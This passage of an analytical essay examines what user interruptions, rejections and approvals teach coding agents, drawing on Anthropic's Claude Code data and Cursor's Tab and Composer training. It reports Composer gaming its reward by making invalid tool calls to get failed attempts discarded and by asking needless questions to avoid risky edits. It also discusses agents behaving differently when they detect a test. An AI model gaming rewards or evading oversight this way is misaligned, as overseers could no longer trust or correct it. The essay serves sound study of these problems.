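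The designer can also restrict information about the driver's attention to the software that calls for help, which needs it to call a distracted driver earlier. The driving policy then cannot wait for the driver to look up before a difficult turn, but a fixed rule outside the learned policy could make the car wait.

Counting all mistakes can reveal evasion under penalties, and it also works here. In the cupboard example, testers would find mistakes in 10% of attempts behind the door, compared with an override rate of 2% there. On the open shelf, the two rates would be almost the same.

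## Whether the lessons hold for coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. Its user can stop it, reject a change or rewrite its code, so its designers also have to decide what an override should teach. They have far more data than robot designers do. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, was handling over 400 million requests a day in 2025.

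### What corresponds to an override

| With a robot | With a coding agent | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The user interrupts the agent while it works | When the user stopped it, but not what it should have done |
| Correction | The user rewrites the agent's code | The code the user preferred |
| Takeover | The user does part of the task, then lets the agent continue | When the user stepped in and what they did |
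| A guardian that checks each action first | The user refuses a command before it runs | The refused command, but not its effects |
| No close equivalent | The user undoes an edit | The edit and its effects |

A user who interrupts a coding agent can also type the reason, so the agent often doesn't have to infer what was wrong. When someone pushes a robot arm that is carrying a cup, the arm has to infer from the push whether the person cares about the cup's height or its tilt.

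A programmer also has more time than a safety driver, who has seconds to react. The programmer can study a proposed edit for as long as they like and then reject that particular edit, which makes it easier to identify the action at fault than in the case of the slipping cup.

A developer can also check whether a rejection was justified by testing the rejected version in a copy of the project. This is usually a more exact replay than a driving simulator's, although tests can't show that the user disliked the design.

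Interrupting an agent is too late once it has done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that run on Claude, the company's language model, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. If such actions occurred independently, a task of 100 actions would include at least one about 55% of the time, though in practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the maker of ChatGPT wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files.

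### How often users interrupt Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
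|---|---|---|
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, these users are doing better than the Volvo drivers, who paid less attention after a month with partial automation.

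But the total number of overrides may not have risen, because a user who checks every command can refuse a bad one before it runs and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People who persist for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes users missed. Measuring that would require counting mistakes in turns nobody interrupted, which Wang and colleagues could do because they had scripted their robot's failures.

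Even explicit approval can be weak evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at each request. A learner that treats each click as a considered judgement makes the same mistake as one that treats a supervisor's silence as approval.

People's reasons for interrupting vary, as they do among Tesla drivers. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. So at least 19% of interruptions need not reflect a mistake by the agent, but a method that penalized every interruption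 would penalize the agent for them anyway.

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. As with robots, fewer interventions alongside more successes suggests growing competence. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may also have become better at giving instructions. All these figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and the rates may have changed since.

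### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and suggests that Claude's pattern of asking shows some awareness of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The frequency of questions can't establish whether Claude is aware of its uncertainty, because an agent that asked questions to avoid work it would probably fail at would also ask more often on hard tasks. A better test would be whether users' answers change what the agent does next.

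### Rewards for accepted suggestions

Cursor has trained its own models on users' responses. Its account of Tab illustrates the reward with a simplified rule: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model should show the first and withhold the second. More generally, rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection set the threshold at t. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

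The reward for acceptance is essential because, with only the penalty for rejection, Tab would do best by never suggesting anything. Similarly, the simulated car that received a fixed penalty for each takeover never left its starting point.

After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. Tab therefore seems to have cut mainly suggestions that users would have rejected, which is an improvement and not just inactivity.

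The software also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that records a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore records a rejection even if the user is still reading a long suggestion. In robotics, Expert Intervention Learning makes the opposite assumption, that a person who does nothing approves, but neither assumption holds if the person isn't looking.

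### What Composer learned from its users

Composer is Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. The paper reports two ways Composer learned to escape negative feedback.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions through which the model reads files or runs commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. For example, if success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an average reward of −0.6, while a discarded attempt counts as 0 because it has no effect on training. Cursor fixed this by including invalid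 calls as negative examples.

El Mhamdi and colleagues had warned that deleting interrupted steps distorts what an agent learns. The distortion was worse in Composer's case because the model's own output determined which examples the software deleted. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it could trigger these deletions deliberately, but the rewards are enough to explain the behaviour without assuming intent.

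In the second, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward, which the post doesn't explain, meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

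This is a documented coding-agent counterpart to robots that avoid penalties by doing too little. It is better evidence than the robot cases in one respect, because Composer was learning from real users, whereas the clearest robot cases came from simulation. But the evidence comes from the company's own brief account.

In a trial on users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures could also improve if the agent attempted only easy edits, so interpreting them requires knowing how often it makes edits.

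Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than on a benchmark, because people who need to get something done will object. This is plausible for needless questions, which users notice at once, but less convincing for code that looks correct and fails months later.

Longer tasks will also change the feedback. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work for several hours before a user checks the result. The user can then judge the complete outcome, which is more informative than a reaction to a single edit. However, a single judgment on hours of work doesn't show which step went wrong, which is the same problem as with the slipping cup, but on a larger scale.

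### Robot findings that remain analogies

Neither Anthropic nor Cursor describes a coding agent that provoked its user into taking over because the user did the job better. This could happen if a designer rewarded a finished program regardless of who wrote it, as HIL-SERL rewards a finished task. The agent could then gain by leaving the difficult parts to the user. Composer also drew the user in by asking questions, but it gained by avoiding a penalty, not from the user's skill.

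The concern about evasion by coding agents also still rests on analogy. The two companies' accounts don't show an agent learning to make its mistakes where users won't look. Anthropic's study measured when people interrupt, but didn't test whether past interruptions had changed what Claude does before the next one.

It is harder to test how coding agents treat overrides than how most robots do, because the text coding agents work with can describe their permissions or how developers supervise them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment. It may then behave differently in a simulated test than it does with users.

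This also limits how useful the proofs about safe interruptibility are for coding agents. The delivery robot at the fork can learn about stops only by experiencing them, but a coding agent might take account of a stop it has only read about. Changing how the software records interruptions would not remove that knowledge.

### What developers' rules say about stopping

Some developers address this with written rules. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models should use good judgement while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section that requires models to support correction and shutdown, make their actions easy to follow, and report signs that oversight has been compromised.

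This asks for more than safe interruptibility, which gives an agent no reason to keep its stop button working.

Under the Spec, a model also should not treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The ideal robot described by Milli and colleagues does roughly the opposite, obeying fewer orders as it becomes surer of what the person wants. Under another Spec rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

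Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. These include a coding model built into GitHub Copilot, according to the code's website. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Training can discourage the second behavior if the reward depends only on finishing the task, because an agent that stops at a restriction then earns less than one that gets past it.

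Neither document is evidence of how a trained model behaves. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Training can also produce behavior the developer did not intend. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but it learned from the reward to ask when an edit was risky.

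To measure the effect of interruptions, a developer could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and compare how they behave when nobody steps in. If the interrupted copy rushes through irreversible steps or asks more needless questions, and the difference persists across repeated training runs, the interruptions have probably changed its behaviour.
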